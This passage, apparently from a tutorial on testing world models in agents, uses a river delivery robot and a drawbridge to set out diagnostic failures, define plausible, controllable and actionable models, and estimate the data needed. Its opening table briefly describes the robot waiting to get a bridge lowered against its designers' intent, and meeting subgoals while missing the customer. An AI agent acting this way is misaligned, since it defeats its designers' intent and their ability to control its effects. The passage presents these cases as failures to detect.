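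| Robot reaches its subgoals but misses the customer | The subgoals leave out something important | Score each subgoal by the chance of reaching the customer |
| Robot waits by a raised bridge to get it lowered, although its designers meant to prevent this | The causal diagram lacks an arrow | Compare how often the bridge comes down with and without a robot nearby |
| Robot keeps its old routes after the boat timetable changes | It relies on stored values, or its world model no longer learns | Let it watch the bridge without making deliveries, then test its route |

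### Plausible, controllable and actionable models

Even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, so a tester needs to state exactly what a test has shown. The September 2026 survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes three increasingly strong claims:

- A *plausible* model preserves the structure that matters for the task as it predicts the future.
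- A *controllable* model also predicts how actions change that future.
- An *actionable* model also produces measurable improvements, for example in planning or learning.

"Controllable" here describes a model whose predictions respond correctly to actions, not a variable that the agent can affect. A controllable model of the river should predict that the robot's choice of route does not affect the drawbridge.

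| Claim | Test that supports it | Result to look for on the river |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Compare forecasts with what happens | A lowered bridge stays down in about 80% of the cases where the model gives 0.8 |
| Controllable | Change only the action, and compare the predicted and actual effects | Calling raises a raised bridge's chance of coming down from 0.4 to 0.7, and choosing the tunnel leaves it at 0.4 |
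| Actionable | Remove the forecast, and compare the results with and without it | The robot delivers 84% of parcels on time with the forecast and 80% without it |

A video model that showed the robot crossing regardless of the command might be plausible, but it wouldn't be controllable. A model could also predict the effects of every action correctly and still not be actionable, if the planner didn't use its predictions or searched too poorly to benefit from them.

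Correct switching points show that the robot responds to the bridge as it would with a good forecast, but a lookup table could produce the same switching points. The survey counts a purely reactive policy as a world model only if an identifiable prediction influences what it does. Testing for this kind of planning therefore also requires changing the prediction itself, such as by overwriting the bridge's predicted position, to see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

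Measuring the improvement takes much more data than finding a switching point. If the tunnel is clear 75% of the time, the tester would need about 900 trips with the forecast and 900 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.
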